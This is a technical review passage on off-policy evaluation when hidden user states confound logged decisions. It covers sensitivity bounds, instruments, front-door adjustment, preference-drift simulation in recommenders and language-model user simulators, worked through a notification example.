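| 1.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.65 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.36 to 0.74 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.29 to 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.66 |
| True value | | 0.40 | 0.50 |

At Λ = 4 the evaluator cannot rank the policies. At Λ = 1.5 the entire range for sending is above the range for holding, so the evaluator would confidently choose the worse policy. The ranges first meet at Λ = 1.81. Each range contains its policy's true value once Λ reaches 2.64. This is less than the true strength of 4 because whether someone returns is only a noisy sign of their state.

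When the policies' ranges overlap, a common rule is to pick the policy with the best worst case. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, give an efficient estimator for a sharp bound on the policy value (the tightest bound that the data and assumptions allow) and prove that it leads to the best policy under this rule. But the rule can still pick the worse policy. In the notification example, sending has the better worst case at every Λ, even though holding is the better policy.

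A worst-case rule also tends to favour actions that are common in the log, because less is unknown about them. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) gives an invented example of patients with a medium biomarker level. The ordinary estimate is higher for standard treatment (0.68) than for intensive treatment (0.62). In the worst case, intensive treatment scores higher (0.55, against 0.48 for standard treatment), largely because 70 per cent of these patients had received it.

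### Small daily influences add up

*Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) extends the model to treatment over several periods, with a separate limit Λ for each. If people who continued the treatment in a given period and people who stopped had all received it throughout, the probability of any given final outcome could differ between the two groups by at most a factor of that period's Λ. The model allows hidden states that persist and respond to earlier treatment, so it suits users whose state changes over time. The bounds cover fixed sequences such as always sending, but not policies that react to what a user does.

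The table applies these bounds to the notification log with Λ = 1.5 on every day, ignoring earlier returns.

| Day | Always send | True value | Always hold | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 to 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.43 to 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.22 to 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.28 to 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.71 | 0.67 |

The ranges widen because the evaluator has to allow for users who left the always-send sequence on any of the five days. By the fifth day, each range is more than half a unit wide, although this Λ limits first-day propensities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

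In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) use a simple example to show how quickly the bias can grow. Each person has a fixed hidden trait, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final reward equals the trait regardless of the actions taken. The logging policy takes action 1 slightly more often for people with trait 1. If the probability is 0.55 for them and 0.45 for everyone else, about 88 per cent of people who received action 1 ten times in a row have trait 1, rising to about 98 per cent after twenty times. An evaluator who assumed there was no confounding would conclude that always taking action 1 is worth almost 1 and always taking action 0 is worth almost 0, when both are worth 0.5.

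Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always open to question when hidden variables may affect every decision. Kausik and colleagues prove a related limit by constructing two worlds that produce the same log but in which the target policy's values differ by 2εH. Here H is the horizon, and ε is how far the hidden variable moves the logging policy's propensity in either direction. With propensities of 0.45 and 0.55 and a horizon of 30 steps, the values differ by 3 out of a possible 30. The hidden variable is drawn anew at each step, so even confounders without memory set a minimum error that grows with the horizon.

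### Confounding at a single decision

The problem is much easier if hidden information influenced only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of sepsis, where a doctor's first decision about antibiotics may depend on undiagnosed conditions, while later treatment follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. Similarly, a salesperson might choose a new app customer's plan after a conversation, and software would then send messages based only on the record. The customer's mood can keep changing in response to those messages, as long as later decisions don't depend on anything unrecorded.

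The limit Γ used by Namkoong and colleagues compares the odds of an action between any two hidden states, so it is larger than Λ for the same log. In the notification example, Γ is 4/0.25 = 16. A simple lower bound divides positive rewards by Γ and multiplies negative rewards by Γ. To get a tighter bound, they fit a pessimistic prediction of the reward for people who received a different action at the confounded step. The regression penalises squared errors Γ times as heavily when the prediction is too high. It needs only one fit for each action available at that step, even if many decisions follow.

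The bounds were tested in a sepsis simulator with up to five steps and a reward of 1 for discharge and −1 for death. The policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. With a true Γ of 5, the tighter bounds ranked immediate antibiotics above no antibiotics for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The simple bounds did so only up to 1.75.

Another simulation concerned children with autism who speak very little. Each child started at random with either a behavioural programme or a speech-generating device, and after 12 weeks a clinician could give the device to children who had started with the programme. That later decision was confounded. In one version, starting with the device was better than adding it later for slow responders, but the ordinary estimate showed the reverse. The bounds at the true Γ of 2 showed that confounding could explain the apparent advantage of adding it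 later. In a version where adding it later was better, the bounds supported this conclusion up to Γ = 4.2. In a version without confounding, the conclusion held up to 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the simple bound.

These results are encouraging, but they come from short simulations with good coverage. Namkoong and colleagues found that coverage became a problem beyond about ten steps. Allowing even two to five confounded decisions would require a different method, because the optimisation would no longer be convex.

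### Hidden states without memory

Another approach allows confounding at every step but assumes that the hidden variable has no memory. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou state the assumption as

p_π(s, u) / p_b(s, u) is the same for every hidden state u,

where p_π and p_b are the long-run frequencies of recorded situation s and hidden state u under the target and logging policies. In other words, among users in the same recorded situation, the mix of hidden states does not depend on which policy is running.

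Each recorded situation then has only one unknown ratio, w(s), which is how much more common the situation would be under the target policy than in the log. Kallus and Zhou search for every set of ratios that is consistent with the log and with some propensities allowed by Λ. The lowest and highest average rewards among these sets are sharp bounds on the policy's value over an infinite horizon. They tested the method on a random walk between two situations and on a three-by-three grid with hidden wind. In the random walk, the bounds always contained the true value of 1.5 when Λ was 3.

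The assumption fails when users tire of notifications. If the service always sent notifications, weary users would be 1.73 times as common as in a long log of the service, and receptive users 0.44 times as common. The assumption requires these two ratios to be equal.

An evaluator who wrongly assumed that weariness has no memory could treat every day in the long log as a separate one-day problem. With the correct Λ for this log, 4.7, this gives a range of 0.39 to 0.75 for sending and 0.20 to 0.63 for holding. The true long-run values are 0.25 and 0.68, both outside their ranges. Even with no limit on Λ, the range for sending would start at 0.33, still above the true value. The bounds allow for uncertainty about how the logged users would have responded, but not for the much wearier group of users that always sending would produce.

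It is less clear whether fixed traits satisfy the assumption. Kallus and Zhou say they do, but Bruns-Smith (2021), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, takes it to require an independent draw at each step. Bruns-Smith's reading seems safer, because if some people permanently dislike notifications, a switch to always sending them will probably change those people's recorded behaviour more than other people's, and the ratios will differ.

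Bruns-Smith's own bounds require independent draws. They combine Λ with a limit on how much the hidden variable can change the probabilities of the next recorded situation. The evaluator then finds the worst-case model that fits the log and both limits. In two of four test problems, the resulting lower bound for the target policy stayed above the logging policy's value at every strength of confounding tested, up to a limit of 10.

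To see how much this assumption tightens the bounds, Bruns-Smith compared them with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which do not need it. Both methods used the true strength of confounding, and only the first decision was confounded. In a grid problem, the target policy was worth −0.36 without confounding. The lower bound was −0.41 assuming independent draws and −2.39 without that assumption. In a small toy problem, the value was 0.52 and the corresponding lower bounds were 0.25 and 0.04. These results are less favourable to one-decision bounds than those of the sepsis and autism simulations.

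Alvarez and Ferrando assume that each hidden factor, such as a brief flare of symptoms during a clinic visit, affects only the current action and the next recorded state, with any later effects passing through that state. This assumption replaces a limit on the strength of confounding. For each recorded state and action, they calculate the range of possible next states in the same way as the assumption-free range above. They then work backwards from the final outcome to get sharp bounds for the whole sequence.

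An example of the method uses published figures for a hypothetical group of a million people with HIV who can receive treatment at two visits. Only the first treatment decision may be confounded. Always treating gives an average CD4 count, a measure of immune health, between 140 and 156 cells per cubic millimetre. None of the other three fixed treatment plans can give an average above 135, so always treating is the best of the four.

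The result is clear because the hidden factor can affect the final count only by changing whether the patient's viral load is high or low at the second visit. Under continued treatment, the average final counts for the two groups are 163 and 130, so any mix of them must be fairly close to the ordinary estimate of 150. A hidden factor that also affected the final count directly could make the range much wider. Alvarez and Ferrando explicitly exclude persistent characteristics such as chronic frailty, and a user's growing distrust of an app would be excluded for the same reason.

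### Instruments

Some logs contain other information that can narrow the range to a single estimate, such as an instrument (for example, a randomly varying cap on notifications). An instrument determines a policy's value only if the evaluator also assumes that the action has the same effect in every hidden state, or that the instrument shifts the propensity by the same amount in every state.

In the notification example, suppose each user randomly gets a loose or a tight cap each day. Under a loose cap, the service notifies 90 per cent of receptive users and 40 per cent of weary ones. Under a tight cap, it notifies 70 per cent of receptive users and no weary ones. The propensities still average 0.8 for receptive users and 0.2 for weary ones.

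| Cap | Notified | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 65% | 43.5% |
| Tight | 35% | 46.5% |

The loose cap raises the share of notified users by 30 percentage points and lowers the return rate by 3 points, so each notification lowers the chance of returning by 3/30 = 0.10. Half of all users got a notification and 45 per cent returned. This gives the correct values for both policies, 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.40 for always sending and 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50 for always holding.

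This works because a notification has the same immediate effect on receptive and weary users. If it had no effect on receptive users and lowered the return rate of weary users by 0.2, the average effect would still be −0.10. But the estimate would be −0.13, because the cap mostly changes whether weary users get a notification.

The estimate of habituation has a similar error. A first-day notification lowers the chance of being receptive on the second day by 0.2 for receptive users and 0.3 for weary ones. After correcting for the immediate effect of second-day notifications, the instrument gives a habituation effect of 0.16 instead of 0.15. This error is small, but it could be much larger if users differed more in how they respond. The calculation also measures the effect of only one extra notification, which may be of little use for predicting the effect of thirty in a row.

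Instruments often only narrow the range of possible values for a treatment rule. Alvarez and Ferrando cite work that uses an instrument at each stage to choose among rules whose values are only partly known, and other work that uses instruments to rank some rules but not others.

### Recorded mediators

A *mediator* is a step between the action and the reward. Judea Pearl's *front-door adjustment* uses a recorded mediator to recover a policy's value despite confounding. The action must affect the user only through the mediator, and the hidden state must affect the mediator only through the action. Each action must also have some chance of producing every value of the mediator.

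Suppose the service selects users for notifications as before, but an unreliable delivery system sends them to 90 per cent of selected users and, by mistake, to 10 per cent of the others. These errors are unrelated to users' moods. The log then has four groups of users, divided by whether they were selected and whether they were sent a notification.

| | Notification delivered | Not delivered |
|---|---|---|
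| Selected | 58% returned | 68% returned |
| Not selected | 22% returned | 32% returned |

The service selected half of the users, so the evaluator averages each column with equal weights. This gives a return rate of 0.40 if everyone receives a notification and 0.50 if nobody does, which are the correct values. Without the mistaken deliveries, the log would contain no unselected users who received a notification, so the calculation would be impossible.

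This approach can work even when users change. The delivery errors depend only on the recorded selection, so the log is unconfounded if delivery is treated as the action. An evaluator can then use ordinary importance weights over several days without modeling weariness. However, the estimates have high variance, because a delivery to an unselected user has a weight of 10. The average squared weight is 5.6 on the first day alone, compared with 2 for the coin-toss log.

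Most mediators that an app records are less suitable. For instance, whether someone looks at a notification depends on their mood. Suppose the log records views instead of deliveries, and selected users see the notification 90 per cent of the time if receptive but only 50 per cent if weary. Unselected users see one 10 per cent of the time in either state. The same calculation now gives 0.42 for seeing a notification and 0.39 for not seeing one, so the estimates again rank the policies incorrectly.

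### Hidden factors for each user and each date

If the hidden variable is a fixed trait, a long record of each user may reveal it. Kausik and colleagues sort users into groups whose recorded situations change in similar ways, evaluate the target policy separately in each group, and average the results, weighted by group size. Their guarantee requires a known number of groups and long enough trajectories. Any two groups must also respond measurably differently to some action in a situation both encounter often enough.

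The method was tested in the sepsis simulator with 60-step trajectories. Diabetes was the hidden trait, and glucose levels were also withheld during the grouping because they would have made diabetes too easy to detect. The method clearly outperformed standard methods that ignored the hidden trait.

The *two-way deconfounder* also allows for hidden events that affect everyone. It assumes that every hidden confounder is either specific to a user and constant over time, such as a lifelong dislike of notifications, or specific to a date and the same for all users, such as a public holiday. The method learns a factor for each user and another for each date, along with a model of how users respond, and then simulates the target policy in that model. The two factors can interact, so a holiday may affect some people more than others.

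However, the assumption rules out changes that are particular to one user. In the notification example, users have no permanent differences and no date is special, but two users can still be in different states on the same day, either by chance or because one got more notifications. With enough data, the user and date factors would capture nothing, and the first-day estimates would remain at 0.58 for sending and 0.32 for holding.

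In a short log, a user's factor might partly reflect their average weariness during the period. This could reduce the bias, but the simulation would then treat the weariness as permanent and leave out the new policy's effect on it. Grouping users has the same weakness, because someone who was receptive in March and weary in April doesn't belong to any single group.

### Choosing Λ

An evaluator who cannot justify any of these structures still has to choose Λ. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers usually set it based on their prior beliefs about the strength of confounding. This arguably makes the conclusion arbitrary. In the notification example, someone who sets Λ = 1.5 will recommend sending, while someone who sets Λ = 4 will make no recommendation, and there is no way to tell from the log which of them is right.

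The evaluator does not have to choose a single value for the strength of confounding. Rawat describes sensitivity analysis as a way to report how quickly a recommendation changes as hidden bias grows. Namkoong and colleagues suggest reporting the *design sensitivity*, the strength of confounding at which a conclusion no longer holds. For the mistaken conclusion that sending is better, the design sensitivity is Λ = 1.81. A reader can translate this into propensities between 0.36 and 0.64 and ask whether the service might have responded to users' moods more strongly than that. Someone still has to make that judgement, but it is easier to discuss in these terms.

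Outside evidence can help. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the people who made the logged decisions, such as doctors. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* uses data from a US job-training programme that randomly assigned eligibility. Using eligibility as an instrument gave a separate set of bounds. The evaluator could compare these with the sensitivity bounds at different values of Λ to see at which values the sensitivity bounds became too cautious.

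The evaluator can also use a recorded variable as a benchmark, measuring how much it changes the odds of an action and assuming that the hidden state changes them no more. If the notification log included the length of the previous session, the evaluator would find that users with a long one had a 68 per cent chance of getting a notification, compared with 50 per cent overall. This gives Λ = 2.1, about half the true value, because session length is a noisy sign of weariness. With Λ = 2.1, the range for sending is 0.43 to 0.69. This still excludes the true value of 0.40, but it overlaps with the range for holding, so the benchmark would stop the evaluator from recommending the worse policy.

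For software, the code may put a firm limit on Λ. Suppose the service responded to a live signal that nobody stored, but its code always kept the probability of a notification between 0.2 and 0.8. With a fitted propensity of 0.5, Λ can then be at most 4, whatever the signal was. The choice of Λ is no longer arbitrary, but the one-day ranges at Λ = 4 are still too wide to rank the policies.

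## Can a learned model of the user replace the missing state?

An evaluator without valid proxies can still try *simulation*, which means fitting a model of how users respond and change, running the target policy on the modelled users, and averaging the simulated rewards. A simulator can run thirty notifications in a row even if the log contains no such sequence, but its results depend on what the model assumes about everything the log leaves out.

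Two simulators can fit the notification log perfectly and still rank the policies in opposite order, as the two worlds that produced the log do. One predicts each return from the user's recorded history alone, while the other assumes users have a hidden mood, either receptive or weary.

| Simulator | Always send, two days | Always hold, two days |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden moods | 1.18 | 0.65 |
| Two hidden moods | 0.74 | 1.09 |

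The simulator with two moods is right, but testing both on new users from the same log would not show it.

Under strong assumptions about the moods, an evaluator can work out the correct simulator from the data. For example, three days of actions and returns are enough if the evaluator knows that there are exactly two moods, that the service reacts only to mood, that returning does not itself change a user's mood, and that these rules are the same every day. Nobody knows this much about real users, and the theoretical guarantees for fitted POMDPs also assume that the model has the right hidden states.

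### Models that depend on the old policy

Even when a log is unconfounded, a model fitted to it can be wrong for a new policy. *Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability* (Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva, 2023) gives an example in which two states look the same in the log. Going up first leads to a state where going up again earns 10, while going down first leads to a state where going up loses 10. A model fitted to a log of agents that always went up would predict a gain of 10 for going up in either state. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique.

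The same problem arose with the coin-toss log, where a model that treated yesterday's return as the user's full state missed most of the habituation. Chaudhari and colleagues correct for this by weighting each logged transition by the product of the importance ratios up to that point. The fitted model then approaches the one they would have fitted to a log of the target policy. In their tests, the weighted model's error fell as the data grew, while the unweighted model stayed biased in most environments.

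The correction reintroduces the large weights that make estimates from long histories noisy, although clipping them often helped in these tests. It also requires that the logging policy used only recorded observations, so it does not solve confounding.

### Predicting how preferences drift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use simulation to predict how a recommender would change what people like. Their log contains the *slates*, or lists of items, that each user saw and the items they chose. It does not contain their preferences, so the method assumes a known rule connecting preferences to choices:

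P(choose x | slate, u) ∝ P(x in slate) · exp(β · xᵀu).

Here u is a vector of the user's preferences, x describes an item, and xᵀu is the item's value to the user. The number β controls how predictable the user's choices are. If one item's value is 1 higher than another's and both are equally common in the slate, the user is 2.7 times as likely to choose it when β is 1, and 55 times as likely when β is 4.

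A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and produces a probability for each possible preference vector. The choice rule turns these probabilities into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the log. To evaluate a new policy, the evaluator uses the network to estimate a user's current preferences, draws a slate from the policy, simulates a choice, adds both to the history and repeats. The simulation can start from a user's logged history or from no history, in which case the network also has to supply the initial preferences.

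Carroll and colleagues tested a learned user model, a neural network, on 10,000 simulated trajectories of ten steps each. The simulated users' preferences drifted towards those they expected the recommender to satisfy. The network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation using the true rules of drift, even when the assumed rule for how users choose items was somewhat wrong. It also reproduced the average drift under a recommender that showed random slates.

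The harder test evaluated recommenders trained to exploit the drift. The table gives each policy's total score under three sets of preferences: users' current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed under random slates.

| Policy and source of the score | Current | Initial | Under random slates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement, true score | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
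| Maximises long-run engagement, true score | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Same policy, learned model's estimate | 5.58 | 1.28 | 2.05 |
| Long-run, with penalties for drift, true score | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Same policy, learned model's estimate | 5.42 | 5.57 | 3.88 |

The learned model ranked the two long-run policies correctly on the sum of the three scores, the comparison Carroll and colleagues emphasise. It did much worse on engagement alone, the usual target of off-policy evaluation. It estimated the difference in engagement between the policies at 0.16, when the true difference was 2.21. Its errors were larger for the policy without penalties, probably because that policy moved users into states that were rarer in the log.

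The test was also favourable because the recommenders that produced the log acted only on recorded slates and choices, so there was no confounding, and because the artificial users followed a fairly simple rule. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on many other beliefs, and expect that modelling them will require more data from more varied policies.

### Which preferences should count?

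In the table above, maximising long-run engagement is the best policy by users' current preferences and the worst by either of the other two standards. More accurate estimates would not resolve this disagreement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalises the problem by giving a person a family of reward functions, so that the value of an event can depend on which preferences the person holds.

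Suppose that when someone joins a news app, they value an investigative report at 0.8 and celebrity gossip at 0.3. After a month of gossip, they value the report at 0.2 and gossip at 0.9. Showing them gossip is then worth 0.9 by their current preferences and 0.3 by their initial ones.

Ordinary off-policy evaluation uses current preferences by default, because each logged reward records the user's reaction at the time. This takes changes of mind into account, but it also gives full credit to a system that changed users to make them easier to please. Scoring by initial preferences removes that incentive but counts all learning and growth as a loss. Carroll and colleagues call it a crude proposal, since a system that optimized only for initial preferences would try to keep users as they were.

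Carroll and colleagues also propose *natural preference shifts*, the way preferences would develop without the recommender's influence. Ideally, these would be the shifts of a user who knew about all available content and could choose freely among it. No such user exists, so they use random slates instead. But random slates are also a policy, and a month of irrelevant articles could make someone lose interest in news.

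Scoring by natural preferences also makes evaluation harder, because it combines the items a user would choose under the new recommender with the preferences the same user would have under random slates. No experiment can observe both for one person, so the score depends on a model. Carroll and colleagues hedge by weighting the three scores equally when training the penalised policy, though equal weights are as much a value judgement as any others.

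### Labels that contain the future

Companies increasingly use language models as simulated users, and they often want users of a particular kind, such as frustrated customers. A common approach is to have a language model label each logged conversation, then train a simulator to write the user's messages given that label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. A customer may have ended up frustrated because the old agent was unhelpful, so the label partly describes the agent.

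In their example, an agent recommends one of two items. Users buy the better item 80 per cent of the time and the worse one 20 per cent of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half the conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained with the label "purchase" or "no purchase" draws each label half the time, then makes the simulated user behave accordingly. If a new agent always recommends the better item, its true success rate is 80 per cent, but its simulated rate is still 50 per cent.

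The general formula compares the probability of a conversation in the simulator with its true probability:

P_sim / P_true = average over labels z of the product over turns t of P_b(z | hₜ₋₁, uₜ) / P_b(z | hₜ₋₁, uₜ, aₜ).

In this formula, uₜ is the user's message, aₜ the agent's reply, hₜ₋₁ the earlier conversation, and P_b a probability under the old agent. For a purchase after the better recommendation, the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the true 0.8 becomes 0.5. The ratio is always 1 if the agent's replies carry no extra information about the label.

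The same mistake would make the policies in the notification example look equal. In the coin-toss log, 45 per cent of users return after the first day. A simulator that draws a "returns" label first would give a return rate of 45 per cent for both always sending and always holding, when the true rates are 40 and 50 per cent.

An evaluator might try to correct the simulated conversations with importance weights. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the ratio needed to correct each user message has a variance of at least η, the variance of the product over T turns is at least

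(1 + η)^T − 1.

In their example, users request A or B equally often. The old agent satisfied everyone who asked for A and half of those who asked for B. A stricter new agent satisfies half of those who ask for A and a tenth of those who ask for B. If the evaluator requests successful conversations, the simulator begins two-thirds of them with A, but the correct share for the new agent is five-sixths. The ratios that correct this mismatch are 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, and their variance is 0.125. If a mismatch of this size recurred at every turn, the variance would be at least 2.2 after ten turns and 33 after thirty. Skipping the correction avoids this variance but leaves the estimate biased.

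### Three ways to keep the future out

One remedy is to use only traits fixed before the conversation, such as how patient someone usually is. Another is to label the user's state at each turn, using only the conversation so far. The simulator then generates a state before each message, and that state can change in response to what the new agent does. A third remedy is to give the simulator a description of the agent, such as its system prompt, so that it can learn how users respond to different kinds of agent.

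Tennenholtz and colleagues tested simulators on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Source of user messages | Turns per conversation | Highly detailed requests | Step-by-step refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Simulator without labels | 3.55 | 11.3% | 32.3% |
| Labels from whole conversations | 7.37 | 24.5% | 28.7% |
| States labelled turn by turn | 4.78 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

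Turn-by-turn states brought simulated conversations close to the length of real ones, but barely made the simulated users' behavior more realistic. The simulated users still wrote detailed requests nearly twice as often as real people and refined their requests much less often.

The other dataset, ConvApparel-V2, contains people shopping for shoes with assistants of different styles. The researchers trained simulators on nine assistants and tested them on four others. With an extremely terse assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per turn. The standard simulator wrote 25.4, and a simulator with both turn-by-turn states and the assistant's prompt wrote 11.8. In conversations of six or more turns, the variance in total words was 7.19 times the human figure for the standard simulator and 1.07 times for the improved one. Word counts are only a rough stand-in for the correcting ratios in the theorem,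 but the test used assistants that the simulators had not seen.

A further test measured how often users became frustrated. Real users became frustrated in 8 to 13 per cent of conversations, depending on the assistant. For simulated users labelled "ends frustrated", the rate was 75 to 78 per cent with every assistant, so it could not be used to tell good assistants from bad ones. Tennenholtz and colleagues then specified only a starting mood and a rule for how the user reacts. With an average reaction rule, frustration ranged from 10 to 17 per cent and was lowest for the same assistant as among real users. With an impatient rule, it was 39 per cent when the assistant was a verbose expert and 10 per cent when it was an empathetic listener. The results for impatient users are plausible, but there was no human data to check them against.

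All of this assumes that the old agent acted only on the recorded conversation. That is reasonable for a chatbot if the company stores everything the model received. It would not hold for a telephone agent who could hear the caller's tone of voice if the log contains only a transcript.

### Simulated users who change with the treatment

A language model that simulates the user can introduce confounding even when the evaluator randomises everything. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) consider an experiment where a language model plays a 30-year-old man talking to one of two health coaches. If one coach uses technical language, the model may infer that the man is a serious athlete. The evaluator, who meant to compare the coaches for the same person, would then be comparing them for two different people.

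The cause is much the same as in the notification log, where a notification was a sign that the user was receptive. The language model fills in the traits that usually go with both the description and the treatment.

Lin and colleagues check for this by asking simulated users about things the treatment could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. The answers should have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. For the notification service, an evaluator could ask about the session before the notification decision. Half of the users in each group should report a long session. If the simulator reproduced the confounding in the log, 68 per cent of notified users and 32 per cent of the others would report one.

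Their tests used a political survey and conversations about books and films, usually with 100 simulated people and 30 trials for each. Most models gave noticeably different answers about fixed traits under the two treatments. Lin and colleagues then added more traits to each person's description, keeping them the same in both groups. In the survey, adding income, education and similar facts at first made the groups less alike for some models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic made them more alike. The estimated effects changed with the first added traits, then levelled off. GPT-OSS-20B improved little in the conversations. Even a stable estimate can still be biased by traits that nobody added.

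### Can language models follow a changing user?

A simulator of evolving users also has to detect when a user has changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this from six months of generated conversation. In one case, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference, and the model has to choose the reply that suits her now.

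The best of 25 models correctly answered 52.8 per cent of the 4,245 five-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question about a changed preference wrong, they chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. However, they were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so much of the difficulty did not come from preferences changing.

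A more direct test gave two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 per cent. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points respectively. The difficulty was therefore largely in inferring the change rather than finding the right passage. People could usually infer it. Given the old preference and the conversation about the life event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new preference on 87 per cent of 60 items.

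Li and colleagues based the rate of change on a 13-week study of 160 people. For 17.5 per cent of planned life events, two to five of six related preferences had moved afterwards by at least three points on a seven-point scale. These changes followed events such as a new job, not an assistant's behaviour, so even a perfect score on the benchmark would not show that a model can predict how a policy changes people.

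Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, give simulated users an explicit hidden state. Before each message, the simulator writes a private thought about the assistant's last reply, along with a rating from 1 to 5 and a few other judgements. On 909 conversations rated by real people, a 12-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ones, compared with 0.30 for a model of the same size playing a user without being trained to. For the largest simulator, the improvement was small and not statistically clear.

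These hidden states are useful for prediction, but they do not supply the missing state. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the training examples from the conversations. It could draw on general knowledge of how people behave, but it had no new information about the particular user. If an unrecorded mood influenced the old policy, guessing that mood from the same conversations would not remove the confounding.

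### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) evaluated a language-model coach that seven students used with their own health data. The log covers 350 turns across 23 sessions, and the students rated 280 of those turns. At each turn, the coach decided whether to use a tool, such as a web search or a program to analyse data, and whether to give a concise or detailed answer.

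The coach did not record its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae fitted them from features of the conversation and the user. They then used importance weighting and a doubly robust estimator to compare four policies. Always using a tool had the highest overall score, 0.304 (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.524), while never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on how the overall score weights its parts. Never using a tool did better on the unweighted measure of tool results and engagement (0.328 against 0.229) and slightly better on satisfaction.

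The estimated effect of always using tools varied widely between types of user. Self-efficacy here means confidence in one's own ability to cope.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in tool results and engagement | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

With seven people in four groups, at least one group has at most one person, so the large loss of satisfaction in the last row could reflect one student's tastes.

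The coach could not react to a mood that left no trace in the conversation or the health data, so a complete record of its inputs might make the log unconfounded. Replaying the language model on stored prompts might then recover its propensities. But the fitted propensities rely on a summary of those inputs. The summary may have missed a difficult question or an irritated message, which would confound the estimates if it made the coach more likely to use a tool and the student more likely to give a low rating. Replies with tools averaged 4.02 stars and the others 4.38, and the difference could be an effect of the tools or of the questions that led the coach to use them.

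The reported checks cannot rule this out. The fitted probabilities of using a tool had an average calibration error of 0.157, which is large enough to distort the weights. Even perfect calibration would not be enough, as the fitted propensities in the notification log showed. Students also left a fifth of turns unrated, and their mood may have affected which turns they skipped.

Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge the small sample and the reconstructed propensities. The estimates are too fragile to use as evidence about which policy is better. Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each turn separately and make no claim about long-run value. Average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth, but the method cannot estimate how a new policy would have changed that decline.

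The study also includes a simulator whose users each have one of the four types as a hidden trait. Rewarding the coach for learning about the user in the first two turns raised the share of goals achieved from 93.5 to 97 per cent. However, the coach identified the trait correctly only 4.5 to 7.5 per cent of the time, with or without this reward, while random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The coach therefore probably did not succeed by identifying its users. The types are also fixed, so the simulator leaves out any change that the coaching causes.

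### Testing a simulator on a change of policy

The most direct way to test a simulator is to check whether it can predict the result of a real experiment. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *UserArena* with data from a large Asian shopping platform. They ran two product-ranking policies in several simulators and compared the simulated difference in click rates with the difference in a real A/B test.

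| Simulator | Next actions predicted correctly | Simulated effect as a share of the real one |
|---|---|---|
| AlignUSER | 25.0% | 0.02 |
| Shop-R1 | 19.0% | 0.16 |
| Customer-R1 | 31.1% | 0.19 |
| STA | 29.0% | 0.30 |
| OPTD | 32.0% | 0.71 |

Customer-R1 and OPTD were almost equally good at predicting what a shopper would do next, but one reproduced 19 per cent of the policy effect and the other 71 per cent. A simulator can predict well on average by learning what shoppers usually do, yet largely miss how they respond to a different ranking. General-purpose models can instead overestimate the policy effect. GPT-6 Sol predicted 1.58 times the real effect and GPT-6 Luna 2.15 times.

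Zhao and colleagues' OPTD learns partly from summaries of what each shopper wanted over the whole session. Such summaries could leak information about the future, as whole-conversation labels do. To limit this, the method leaves specific products, actions and outcomes out of the summaries and caps the summaries' influence on training. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of policies, so OPTD's advantage may not hold for other policies.

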